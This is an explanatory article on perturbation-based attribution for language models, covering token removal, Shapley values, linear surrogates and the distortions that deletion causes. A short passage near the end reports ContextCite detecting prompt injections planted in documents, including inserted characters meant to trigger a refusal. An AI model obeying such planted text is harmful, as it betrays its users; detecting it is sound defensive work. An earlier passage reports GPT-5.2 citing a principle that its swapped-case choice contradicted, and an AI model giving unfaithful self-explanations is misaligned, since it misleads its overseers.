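# Perturbation-based attribution for large language models: token removal and its alternatives

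## What attribution is and how a perturbation method works

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each part of a prompt influenced a language model's output. An experimenter changes one part of the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Parts that cause larger changes get higher scores. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century "method of difference", which finds a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance.

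### What a language model computes

A large language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these pieces, and not always where a reader would. For example, it may cut "spending" into "sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). The model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and for each token it stores a vector (a long row of numbers) called an embedding. The rest of the computation uses these vectors. Some perturbation methods exploit the fact that an experimenter can change an embedding by any amount, however small, but can only swap a token for another token.

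At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response then follows from the chain rule of probability, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, set out: multiply the probability of the first response token given the prompt by that of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. Products of many numbers below one shrink fast, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response r of n tokens,

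log P(r | x) = log P(r₁ | x) + log P(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The formula applies even if the model would not actually write r. The experimenter can therefore hold the original response fixed, change the prompt, and compute how probable the same words are after the changed prompt. Suppose the response has two tokens, and the original prompt gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The whole response then has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.30 (in natural logarithms). If a change to the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.25 and leaves the second the same, the log-probability falls to −3.00. The difference of 0.69 is the logarithm of two, because the response has become half as likely.

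### One prompt and one output

Miglani and colleagues at Meta illustrate Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, with the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." Attribution means working out which parts of the prompt pushed the model towards that continuation, and how strongly. The result applies only to this prompt and continuation. It does not show how the model treats lawyers in general or which internal components produced the output.

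The problem with asking a model to explain its own output is that the explanation is more text from the same process. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, object that such an explanation justifies an output without isolating the inputs behind it, and that it may be plausible but made up. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision being explained.

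A model's explanations of its own answers still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of closely related questions. Other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, first without and then with its explanation of its answer to the first. Depending on the model tested, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors, but between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. A perturbation method tests a model in the same way, by changing the input and checking how the output changes.

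### The four choices

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 explanation methods, many of which had looked unrelated, can each be described by three choices: how to remove a feature of the input, what model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. They then built more than sixty new methods by combining the options in new ways. Their framework takes the features, such as a patient's age, as given. Text has no ready-made features, so for a prompt we must first choose what unit of text to treat as a feature, which brings the number of choices to four.

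A unit is whatever the experimenter changes as one block and scores with one number. It can be a single token, but Miglani and colleagues point out that changing "Palm" alone may leave a city name that doesn't exist in Florida. They let users group tokens into words, phrases or sentences, and recommend joining related units, such as a city with its state or a name with its pronoun. Rezaee and colleagues use whole sentences because they consider a token ambiguous outside a complete thought. Larger units also require fewer altered prompts. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences, changing each token once takes 1,000 altered prompts, while changing each sentence once takes 50. However, a sentence's score does not show which of its words mattered. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) compromise by scoring sentences first and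 then splitting only a few of them into phrases or words.

The experimenter then changes the input by deleting the unit, replacing it with a blank, a mask, or another word, rewording the passage, or adding random numbers to the embeddings. Most methods remove the unit in some way, so it has only two states, present and absent.

Then she has to measure how much the output changed. One option is to use the log-probability of the original response, as in the two-token example above. Captum sums it over the response tokens, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues average it, which makes responses of different lengths easier to compare but doesn't change the ranking of units within one response. The other option is to let the model write a new response to the altered prompt and compare the two texts for similarity of meaning. These measures can disagree. If the new response makes the same statement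 in other words, the original wording may have become much less probable even though the meaning is unchanged. The probability of an answer may also fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without the answer changing, in which case comparing the texts will show no difference.

Finally, the method needs a rule for turning many measurements into one score per unit. The simplest rule, leave-one-out, changes each unit alone and uses the resulting drop as that unit's score. The Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over all orders in which the units could be added to the prompt. A third approach fits a linear model to the outputs of many randomly altered prompts and uses its coefficients as the scores. These rules divide credit differently when the units' effects depend on one another.

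The Palm Coast example shows all four choices. The units are the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. The change replaces each with another value of the same kind. The measure is the probability of the listed interests, and the rule is the Shapley value. Miglani and colleagues found that the city scored +1.08 for golfing and −0.88 for hiking, while "Dave" scored +0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking. They read the scores for "Dave", together with similar signs for "His", as a possible gender bias. One prompt cannot establish a bias, but it suggests where to look for one.

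### Gradients and attention

Two other families of methods use the model's internals. Gradient-based attribution computes the derivative of the output with respect to each number in each token's embedding and combines the results into a score per token. Covert and colleagues describe this as an infinitesimal perturbation. It is fast, because a single backward pass through the network covers every token, but it requires the model's weights, and a derivative describes only very small changes. Where the function has flattened out, the gradient can be close to zero even for an input that matters. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, calls this problem saturation. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up the gradients along a line from a reference input to the real one, which takes many more passes. Attention-based attribution uses the weights with which the model's layers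 draw information from other tokens. The model already computes these weights when it runs, and they make attractive pictures. But each layer mixes information from many tokens before the next layer reads it, so a weight in one layer does not trace a path from prompt to output. Shilpika and colleagues recount that Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different attention patterns can yield similar predictions. Later researchers replied that much depends on what one means by an explanation. A perturbation method avoids this dispute because it observes what the model does with a different input.

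### Models behind an API

Perturbation methods also have a practical advantage, which is that most of them work through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Companies offer many of the strongest models only this way and keep the weights to themselves. Users can't get gradients or attention from these models, but anyone with an account can change a prompt and send it again. The exception is embedding noise, which requires access to the vectors inside the model.

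Some measures cannot be used through an API, though. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can easily read its log-probabilities, but vendors have only ever provided some of them and now provide fewer. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that returned the log-probability of each token the model had written, plus those of at most five alternatives at each position. That may be enough for a one-word answer, but it is not enough for a long fixed response, because the model soon writes something else when the prompt is altered, and the API then returns probabilities for the new text.

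Since then, some vendors have withdrawn even this much. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported getting log-probabilities from both models by setting the reasoning effort to none. On Google's forum, a reply to J_Kvt's thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* said that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. It lists the request for log-probabilities as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

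When a model doesn't provide log-probabilities, the experimenter has to compare the texts of its responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several ways to score a pair of responses. One measures the angle between vectors that represent the two texts. Another, BERTScore, compares the texts token by token using a vector for each token. A third uses a separate model to assess whether one text entails the other. Some of these produced attributions that closely resembled those from log-probabilities. This is encouraging, but the two models for which they had log-probabilities were small (306 million and 770 million parameters), and the tasks were summarising a text and answering questions about one, where the response stays close to the prompt. The results don't show whether the resemblance holds for a large model writing freely.

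Comparing texts is also complicated by chance, because a model that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt in two different ways, and the difference will look like an effect of the perturbation. The usual remedy is to lower the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, but Anthropic's documentation states that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. An experimenter working with these models must send each prompt several times, including the unaltered one, and check that the perturbation changes the output more than sampling alone does. These repeated runs multiply the amount of computation, which Rezaee and colleagues already call prohibitive for generated text.

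### Plausible scores and faithful ones

Attribution scores can look right without reflecting what the model did. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is accurate. It is faithful if it reflects what the model was doing when it produced the response.

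An attribution can be plausible without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to classify a glowing film review as positive or negative, and put four worked examples in the prompt. One example was also a glowing review, labelled "Positive". Most readers would expect it to favour the answer "Positive", but its score was −0.28, the most negative of the four, meaning that including it made the correct answer less likely. The score's implausibility is not evidence against it, because models do respond to prompts in ways that surprise people, and a method that returned only expected results would be little help in finding those cases.

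A perturbation score is faithful in one respect, because it records how much the output actually changed after a specific change to the prompt. But it may not show what the model relied on when it processed the *original* prompt. If the altered prompt is a garbled sentence of a kind that was rare in the training data, the output may have changed because the sentence was garbled.

Every score is thus a difference between two runs, and its meaning depends on the change made for the second run. One of Captum's code examples replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", so the city's score measures how much more Palm Coast favoured golf than Seattle did. If the experimenter draws the replacement at random from a list of cities, the comparison is with a typical city. If she deletes the name, the comparison is with a prompt that mentions no city and is also a damaged sentence. If she rewrites "lives in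 Palm Coast" as "has his home in Palm Coast", the city stays the same and the score measures the effect of the wording. Palm Coast might well score high against Seattle and close to zero against another town on the Florida coast, and both scores would be correct because each is relative to a different city.

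## Removing tokens and scoring their presence or absence

Because removal leaves each unit of text either present or absent, the experimenter can describe every altered prompt by a row of zeros and ones. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call such a row an ablation vector, "ablation" being the usual word for taking a part away to see what it did. Number the units from 1 to d, and let z be a row of d digits in which 1 means that a unit stays and 0 means that it goes. For a prompt of three sentences, z = (1, 0, 1) stands for the prompt without its second sentence. Write x(z) for the altered prompt and r for the original response. The value of the row is then

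v(z) = log P(r | x(z))

There are 2ᵈ possible rows. An attribution method measures v for some of them and turns the measurements into d scores.

The notation doesn't specify how to treat a unit marked zero. ContextCite deletes the unit and joins the remaining text, though replacing the unit with a placeholder would also fit the definition. Other methods replace the unit with a mask, or leave the text unchanged and block the model's attention to the unit's tokens.

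### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and linear fits

Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with d prompts that each lack one unit:

LOOᵢ = v(1, …, 1) − v(1, …, 0, …, 1), with the zero in place i

This takes d + 1 calls to the model, which is few for a short prompt but many for a long document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an average of 166 sentences per article in TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 872 in the longest. Explaining one answer about the longest article would take 873 calls, none of which would remove two sentences at once.

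The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members, covers the other combinations too. It averages a unit's effect on v over all orders in which the units could arrive in an empty prompt. Many orders share the same set S of earlier arrivals, so Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, write the average as a sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

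The sum runs over every set S that lacks unit i, and v(S) is the value of the row with ones for the units in S. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. With three units, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single units and 1/3 for the pair, so each size of set has the same total weight.

A unit that never changes v gets a Shapley value of zero, and two units with the same effect in every combination get equal values. Leave-one-out also has both properties, but only Shapley values always add up to the difference in v between the full prompt and the empty one. Computing them exactly for d units takes 2ᵈ calls, even if the experimenter stores and reuses each measurement. That is 1,024 calls for ten units and more than a million for twenty.

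A linear surrogate is a simple function that imitates v. The experimenter measures v for some random rows and finds the intercept b and the weights w (the scores) that make

v(z) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

as accurate as possible over those rows. LIME, published in 2016, works this way: *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes it as sampling points around an input, recording each as a binary vector of included and excluded features, and fitting an interpretable model to the vectors. Versions of the method differ mainly in which rows they draw and how much each row counts. LIME gives more weight to rows close to the full prompt. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives a row with m ones the weight

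π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, m) × m × (d − m) ]

where C(d, m) is the number of rows with m ones. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty prompt, so the fit must match v exactly at those two points. A fit to all 2ᵈ rows with these weights returns the Shapley values, and a fit to a sample of rows approximates them.

ContextCite draws rows uniformly, so a typical altered prompt lacks about half its units. It replaces v with the log-odds of the response, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the response's probability, and fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty sets many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose LASSO because they had found that a handful of sentences usually accounts for a generated statement. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 calls were enough to pick out the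 two sentences mainly responsible. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. ContextCite can work with so few because it assumes that most of the weights are zero, so it would do worse on an answer that drew a little on every sentence.

In the Antarctica example, the effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A linear function fits that pattern well, but it fits badly when units can substitute for one another.

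### The doctor and his patient

In *XPrompt*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give the example of the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The story depends mostly on "doctor" and "patient", but a model can guess either word from the other, so removing just one changes little. They argue that leave-one-out would therefore rank "his" as the most important word.

Some invented numbers show what happens. Treat only the two nouns as units and measure v relative to the full prompt:

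v(11) = 0, v(10) = v(01) = −0.2, v(00) = −4

Removing either noun alone makes the original story about 18 per cent less probable, and removing both makes it about 55 times less probable. Leave-one-out gives each noun a score of 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. The two scores add up to 0.4, although removing both nouns lowers the log-probability by 4.

The Shapley value averages a token's gain over the two orders in which the tokens can be added. Adding "doctor" first raises v from −4 to −0.2, a gain of 3.8. Adding it after "patient" raises v from −0.2 to 0, a gain of 0.2. Its score is therefore 2.0. "Patient" also scores 2.0, so the two scores add up to 4.

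A linear surrogate fitted to all four rows with equal weight also gives each noun 2.0, but its predictions are off by 0.9 for every one of the four prompts. An exact formula needs a term for the two words together:

v(z) = −4 + 3.8z₁ + 3.8z₂ − 3.6z₁z₂

The interaction coefficient of −3.6 is negative because the second noun adds much less once the first is present. With only one score per word, a reader who sees 2.0 and 2.0 can't tell whether each word contributes 2.0 independently or whether either word alone would produce nearly the full effect.

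Shapley values deal with the redundancy but still use the same perturbation. Of the 2.0 points that "doctor" receives, 1.9 come from the step that starts at v(00), which is the value for the prompt "Write a story about the and his". Any effect of that odd wording on the model's output is included in the score for "doctor", and averaging over more orders will not remove it.

Chang and colleagues search directly for the k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the response, with k fixed in advance. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a prompt of 200 tokens contains about 2.5 billion sets of five. Their algorithm, which needs the model's weights, computes one gradient to choose a starting set, then repeatedly tries swapping a removed token for a kept one and accepts the swap if the response becomes less probable. Scoring tokens jointly suits redundant words such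 as "doctor" and "patient", but the method doesn't rank the tokens within the set.

### Applying the rules to generated text

For models that return only text, *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the answer to each altered prompt with the original answer. It represents each answer by its TF-IDF vector, a list of word counts that gives less weight to common words, and uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the value. This is simple and works through any API, but it compares vocabulary, so replacing "doctor" with "physician" throughout an answer lowers the similarity even though the meaning is the same.

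TokenSHAP draws a random fraction of all token combinations and always adds the d leave-one-out prompts, each of which lacks exactly one token. With these prompts, the estimates stayed close to the exact values even when the method sampled few other combinations, while small samples without them produced mostly noise. For a fixed sampling ratio, the number of calls still grows exponentially with prompt length. A prompt of 20 tokens requires about 105,000 calls at a ratio of 0.1.

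TokenSHAP's algorithm also doesn't match its formula. The formula averages a token's contributions to randomly drawn sets, as an estimate of the Shapley value should. The algorithm takes the average similarity of the prompts with the token and subtracts the average for those without it. If the prompts are a uniform sample, this estimates the Banzhaf value, which weights every combination equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every size of combination equally. The two values are the same for two units, but for longer prompts the Banzhaf value depends mostly on texts with about half their tokens missing.

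To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they scored lower than the real words. The difference in mean score between real and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 was asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted, so their difference of 0.017 gives an idea of how large a gap can arise by chance. TokenSHAP's difference was larger, but not by a wide margin.

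Naudot and colleagues analyse a further problem, randomness in the model's answers. In the sum of all the Shapley values, the value of each partly filled prompt appears with both a plus and a minus sign and cancels. If the model writes a new answer each time, the two values differ and leave a remainder, so the scores no longer add up to the total. Reusing one stored answer per prompt restores the sum but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers makes the scores less variable but does not restore the sum. Naudot and colleagues also tried a rule that needs less computation. It computes Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring units and keeps everything outside the window in place. They gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. The stored version agreed most consistently with the ordinary Shapley computation, leave-one-out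 fluctuated, and a window of three fell in between.

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, is designed for long inputs and scores sentences before phrases or words. In their summarisation tests, they selected at most three sentences after the first round and used a parser to split them into phrases of up to ten tokens. In question answering, they split the top sentence into words. If an article has 30 sentences and the three selected ones yield 15 phrases, the second round has 42 units (27 whole sentences and 15 phrases), while a word-by-word analysis might have 600.

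MExGen can score units by leave-one-out or by one of two other rules, C-LIME and L-SHAP, for which the number of altered prompts grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate to ten altered prompts per unit and removes at most three units at a time (LIME uses thousands of prompts by default, however short the text). L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing a unit together with up to two neighbours, each within two places of it. Both rules keep the altered prompts close to the original, but they can miss some redundancy. If each word of the doctor prompt is a unit, "patient" is three places from "doctor", so L-SHAP with these settings would never remove the two together. C-LIME could remove both, but it could not remove four sentences that state the same fact all at once.

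MExGen uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns output into a number. Besides the log-probability and the text comparisons described in the previous section, it includes BARTScore, the probability that a second model assigns to the original response when given the new one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed attribution scores with one scalarizer and evaluated them with another. Scores from log-probabilities performed best across the different evaluation scalarizers, and BERTScore came closest to them when only text was available. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, respondents found the BERTScore explanations more faithful than the log-probability ones. The survey is weak evidence about the model because a person looking at highlighted text can judge only how plausible the highlighting is.

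The more elaborate rules improved only modestly on leave-one-out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text until a fifth of the tokens were gone, measuring how far the output score fell as they went. On one set of news summaries by a small model, C-LIME scored 14.7 and leave-one-out 14.1. For the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, the largest gain over leave-one-out was from 28.3 to 31.7. Either these texts contained little redundancy, or finding it did little to raise a method's score on this test.

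The number of calls varies enormously between the rules:

| Rule | Calls for d units | d = 10 | d = 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 11 | 99 |
| Exact Shapley values, with stored results | 2ᵈ | 1,024 | about 3 × 10²⁹ |
| TokenSHAP with a sampling ratio of 0.1 | 0.1 × (2ᵈ − 1) | 102 | about 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Shapley values in a sliding window of three | up to 8 × (d − 2) | 64 | 768 |
| C-LIME, one round | 10d | 100 | 980 |
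| ContextCite | chosen in advance | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 |

### Making removal cheaper

Uniform sampling uses many model calls on combinations that provide little information. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results from earlier altered prompts to choose each new one. The method maintains a probability distribution over the weights of a linear surrogate. At each step, it draws one set of weights from that distribution, keeps the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, measures the response's log-probability and updates the distribution. Sentences with uncertain weights are kept in some prompts and removed from others, so the method continues to test them.

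The method was tested on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. With 40 calls per question, its top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for SHAP. The advantage shrinks as the number of calls grows, and on news summaries SHAP was slightly ahead at 60 calls. Pan and colleagues report that the method needs up to 30 per cent fewer calls, but acknowledge that broader sampling may do better when many calls are available.

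*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by using a smaller model to select the sources that the large model scores. Using an even smaller model or discarding more sources makes the method faster but less accurate.

Interactions such as the −3.6 between "doctor" and "patient" take more computation to find, because there are so many possible pairs and larger groups. *SPEX* (2025) can search for them among more than 1,000 units, but it needs tens of thousands of calls to the model. It also assumes that only a few interactions matter, and can fail if that is wrong. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth as many calls. It fits a set of decision trees to the outputs for masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees, relying on the observation that a large group of interacting units usually contains smaller groups that interact too. It reconstructed the model's outputs 20 per cent more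 faithfully than methods that score each unit separately.

Another way to reduce the number of model calls is to predict the effect of removal instead of measuring it each time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that makes this prediction from the model's attention heads, components that each compute their own attention weights. Some heads attend to the parts of a text that matter for the answer and others to apparently unrelated parts, which is one reason plain averages of attention are unreliable. AT2 instead learns one coefficient per head, so that the weighted sum of attention predicts how much the response's probability falls when a source is removed. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of a single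 pass.

AT2 uses less total computation, including training, than a surrogate that needs 32 calls per response once it has been applied to about 2,000 responses. Its scores were about as accurate as those of surrogates fitted separately to each example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. It also worked for attributing a reasoning model's answers to its intermediate thoughts. AT2 needs access to the attention weights, so it can't be used with most commercial models. Because it learns from removals, it also learns any distortion that removal introduces.

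*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeated removals altogether. It uses a language model to split an answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point, then calculates Shapley values from the ratings. These ratings are useful for citations, but they do not measure how much a source influenced the answer. A source can support a statement that the model would have made without it, and the model can make an unsupported statement because it misread a source.

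### What presence and absence can tell apart

Removal is often a good choice for whole sentences and documents. An article is usually still readable with one sentence missing. People ask whether an answer depended on a retrieved document being present, and removing the document tests this. Removal also needs no second model to propose replacements and no decision about which replacements are fair. Leave-one-out on a fixed response gives the same scores each time and takes one extra call per unit, while methods that try several alternatives need several.

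Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a text given to the model. The planted text received the highest score in more than 95 per cent of cases, although two of the test sets held only about twenty prompts each. In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, into which the researchers had inserted characters designed to cause a refusal. ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to a different sentence, about a protester who had set himself on fire outside the United Nations. The model also refused when the researchers left out the inserted characters.

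That finding identifies the sentence but not what in it affected the model's output. It may have been the subject of suicide, the mention of a political protest or a single word. Removing words one at a time would narrow the search, but the weaknesses of removal begin to matter at that level.

Token removal can be called coarse for two separate reasons, because it allows a token only two states and because taking a token away is a large change. If one stood for "doctor" and zero for "physician", there would still be two states, and every formula in this section would still apply, but the change would be small. Replacing "doctor" with "violin", "seven" and "quickly" in turn would give four states, but each replacement would be a large change.

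Because each token is either present or absent, a score can't show which of the token's properties mattered. Removing "doctor" removes the specific token, its medical meaning, its role as the noun after "the", and its lower-case form all at once. Its score could be equally high whether the story depended on having some noun in that place, on medicine, or on that exact word. Replacing it with "physician" would change the token but keep the meaning and grammar, "teacher" would keep the grammar but change the meaning, and "DOCTOR" would change little except the written form. None of these words appears in any of the 2ᵈ prompts that removal can produce, so no sampling scheme or weighting rule can separate the explanations.

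## How deletion changes more than the information a token carries

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and linear surrogates all treat an altered prompt as the original with some information missing and everything else unchanged. This is roughly true when an experimenter removes one article from a set of retrieved documents. It is much less true of a single word, because the neighbouring words depend on it for their grammar and often for their meaning. Deleting the word changes its neighbours' grammar and meaning too, so its score combines the effects of all these changes.

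### What else changes

The most common side effect of deleting a token is broken grammar. In "The nurse gave the patient the wrong dose", the important word is "wrong", and the sentence is still grammatical without it. "Gave" is easy to guess, but deleting it leaves "The nurse the patient the wrong dose", which isn't a sentence. The output may therefore change more without "gave" than the word's meaning would justify.

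Deleting words can affect a model even when the meaning stays the same. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to remove punctuation and common words such as "the" and "in" from test questions, but only where this would not change the meaning. All four models they tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0 to 40.3 per cent. Razzhigaev and colleagues think that models use these tokens to store information about the preceding text, because they could reconstruct that text more easily from the internal vectors of articles and punctuation marks than from those of nouns. Alternatively, the models may have done worse because they had seen less text with such words and punctuation missing. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. In either case, unless GPT-4o often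 misjudged what was safe to delete, a word can affect the output for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

Deletion can also produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "not" from "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" gives "The patient is allergic to penicillin". The score for "not" then reflects the difference between two contradictory medical records, although a reader might assume that the second record leaves the allergy unspecified. A check for odd text would not catch this case.

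Deleting a word can change what a modifier describes. Removing "business" from "a small business owner" leaves "a small owner", where "small" describes the person instead of the business. The score for "business" therefore includes the effect of describing the owner as small.

Deleting a token also moves every later token one position earlier, and language models use position as part of their input. In most prompts a shift of one position probably does little, but some researchers avoid it. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in a model's reasoning, replaces a sensitive phrase of k tokens with k copies of a placeholder so that later tokens keep their positions. Shilpika and colleagues note that many implementations of removal use a stand-in token to keep the length or the tokenization stable.

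Deleting a token from the text can change how the remaining text is tokenized, because a tokenizer usually attaches the space before a word to the word's first token. For example, deleting " sp", the first token of " spending", from "government spending" leaves "governmentending", which the tokenizer may split differently. If the experimenter deletes the token from the token sequence instead, the model receives "government" followed directly by "ending", a sequence that may be very rare in its training data.

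Deleting part of a name causes the same problem. In the Captum example, deleting "Palm" leaves "Dave lives in Coast, FL". The model might read "Coast" as an unknown town or as the seaside, or it might recover "Palm Coast" from "Coast" and "FL". Each possibility would give "Palm" a different score. Miglani and colleagues warn that a model's outputs may be inaccurate for inputs like this, which fall outside the natural range of text. If the model can recover the name from either half, both halves get low scores, as "doctor" and "patient" did under leave-one-out.

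### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

The two main errors caused by deletion push a word's score in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original response has a log-probability of −2.0, and that it would have −3.0 after a natural prompt that lacked only the information in one word. That information is then worth 1.0. If deleting the word garbles the sentence and the log-probability drops to −3.6, the word scores 1.6. If the model can infer the word from its neighbours, the log-probability may drop only to −2.2, giving a score of 0.2. The experimenter never observes the −3.0, so she can't tell that the first score is too high or the second too low. Both errors can also affect the same word and partly cancel.

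Models are good at guessing missing words. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) masked one content word in each of many test items and asked Qwen3.8-27B to recover it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model named it exactly in 23 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the test. When the word could also appear in the other sentence of a pair, this rose to between 43 and 70 per cent. These figures exclude near misses such as "physician" for "doctor". The results show how much of the deleted information the context still contained, though a model that can name a word on request may not fill it in while answering another question.

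A low score for a guessable word, such as 0.2, correctly indicates that the output would change little without the word, but it may be badly misleading about whether the model used the word when it was there.

The model may also fill in the missing information incorrectly. *Delta -- Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Text Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "There is a moldy banana on the table. The color of the banana is". With "moldy" masked, the model can produce an answer that would suit most bananas but not this one. The score for "moldy" therefore measures the difference between a moldy banana and the model's default banana, which the experimenter didn't choose and may not know.

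An odd input doesn't always raise a score. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes image classifiers that chose the wrong class when any small part of a picture was masked. They seemed to respond more to the pattern of the mask than to the rest of the picture, and LIME's explanations of their predictions became inconsistent and hard to tell from random ones.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar drift in large language models. One of their tests was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With ordinary text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52 per cent of the items. With all the nouns removed, it gave one answer to 87 per cent. If a model's original answer is also the one it defaults to, deleting a noun can make that answer more probable, and the noun's score is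 then too low or even negative.

To correct for this drift, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took each answer's score and subtracted its average over all items with the same kind of damage. By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro seemed to keep only 22 per cent of its above-chance performance without nouns, but after the correction it kept 49 per cent. The correction needs many items that share a fixed set of answers, so it can't be used to explain a single free-form response.

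### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

The usual worry about removal is that it produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that earlier writers had not explained properly why this matters. Their argument has four premises:

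1. Every importance score compares the real input with an altered one.
2. The altered input generally contains something that the model did not meet in training, such as a mask token in the middle of a review.
3. The model had no data from which to learn a response to such inputs. Its response therefore depends largely on its designers' choices and on the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data.
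4. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against an answer.

The scores therefore mean something different from what people expect. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a classifier that learns from a sentiment dictionary whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word, the experimenter replaces it with a mask token. Each input is one word long, so every altered input is just the mask token, and nothing in the dictionary determines how the classifier should respond to it.

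Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained with different seeds, both give a positive label a probability of 0.9 when the word is "good" and 0.7 when it is "decent". When the mask replaces the word, the first copy gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.8. Subtracting the masked probability gives "good" a score of 0.4 and "decent" 0.2 with the first copy, but 0.1 and −0.1 with the second. "Decent" therefore appears to be evidence for a positive label with the first copy and against it with the second, even though both copies give the same probability when the word is present.

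Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model does worse on altered inputs, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar form of the input. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model the cause of the drop is clear, because the experimenter replaced some features and that changed the prediction. What the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model with different training data.

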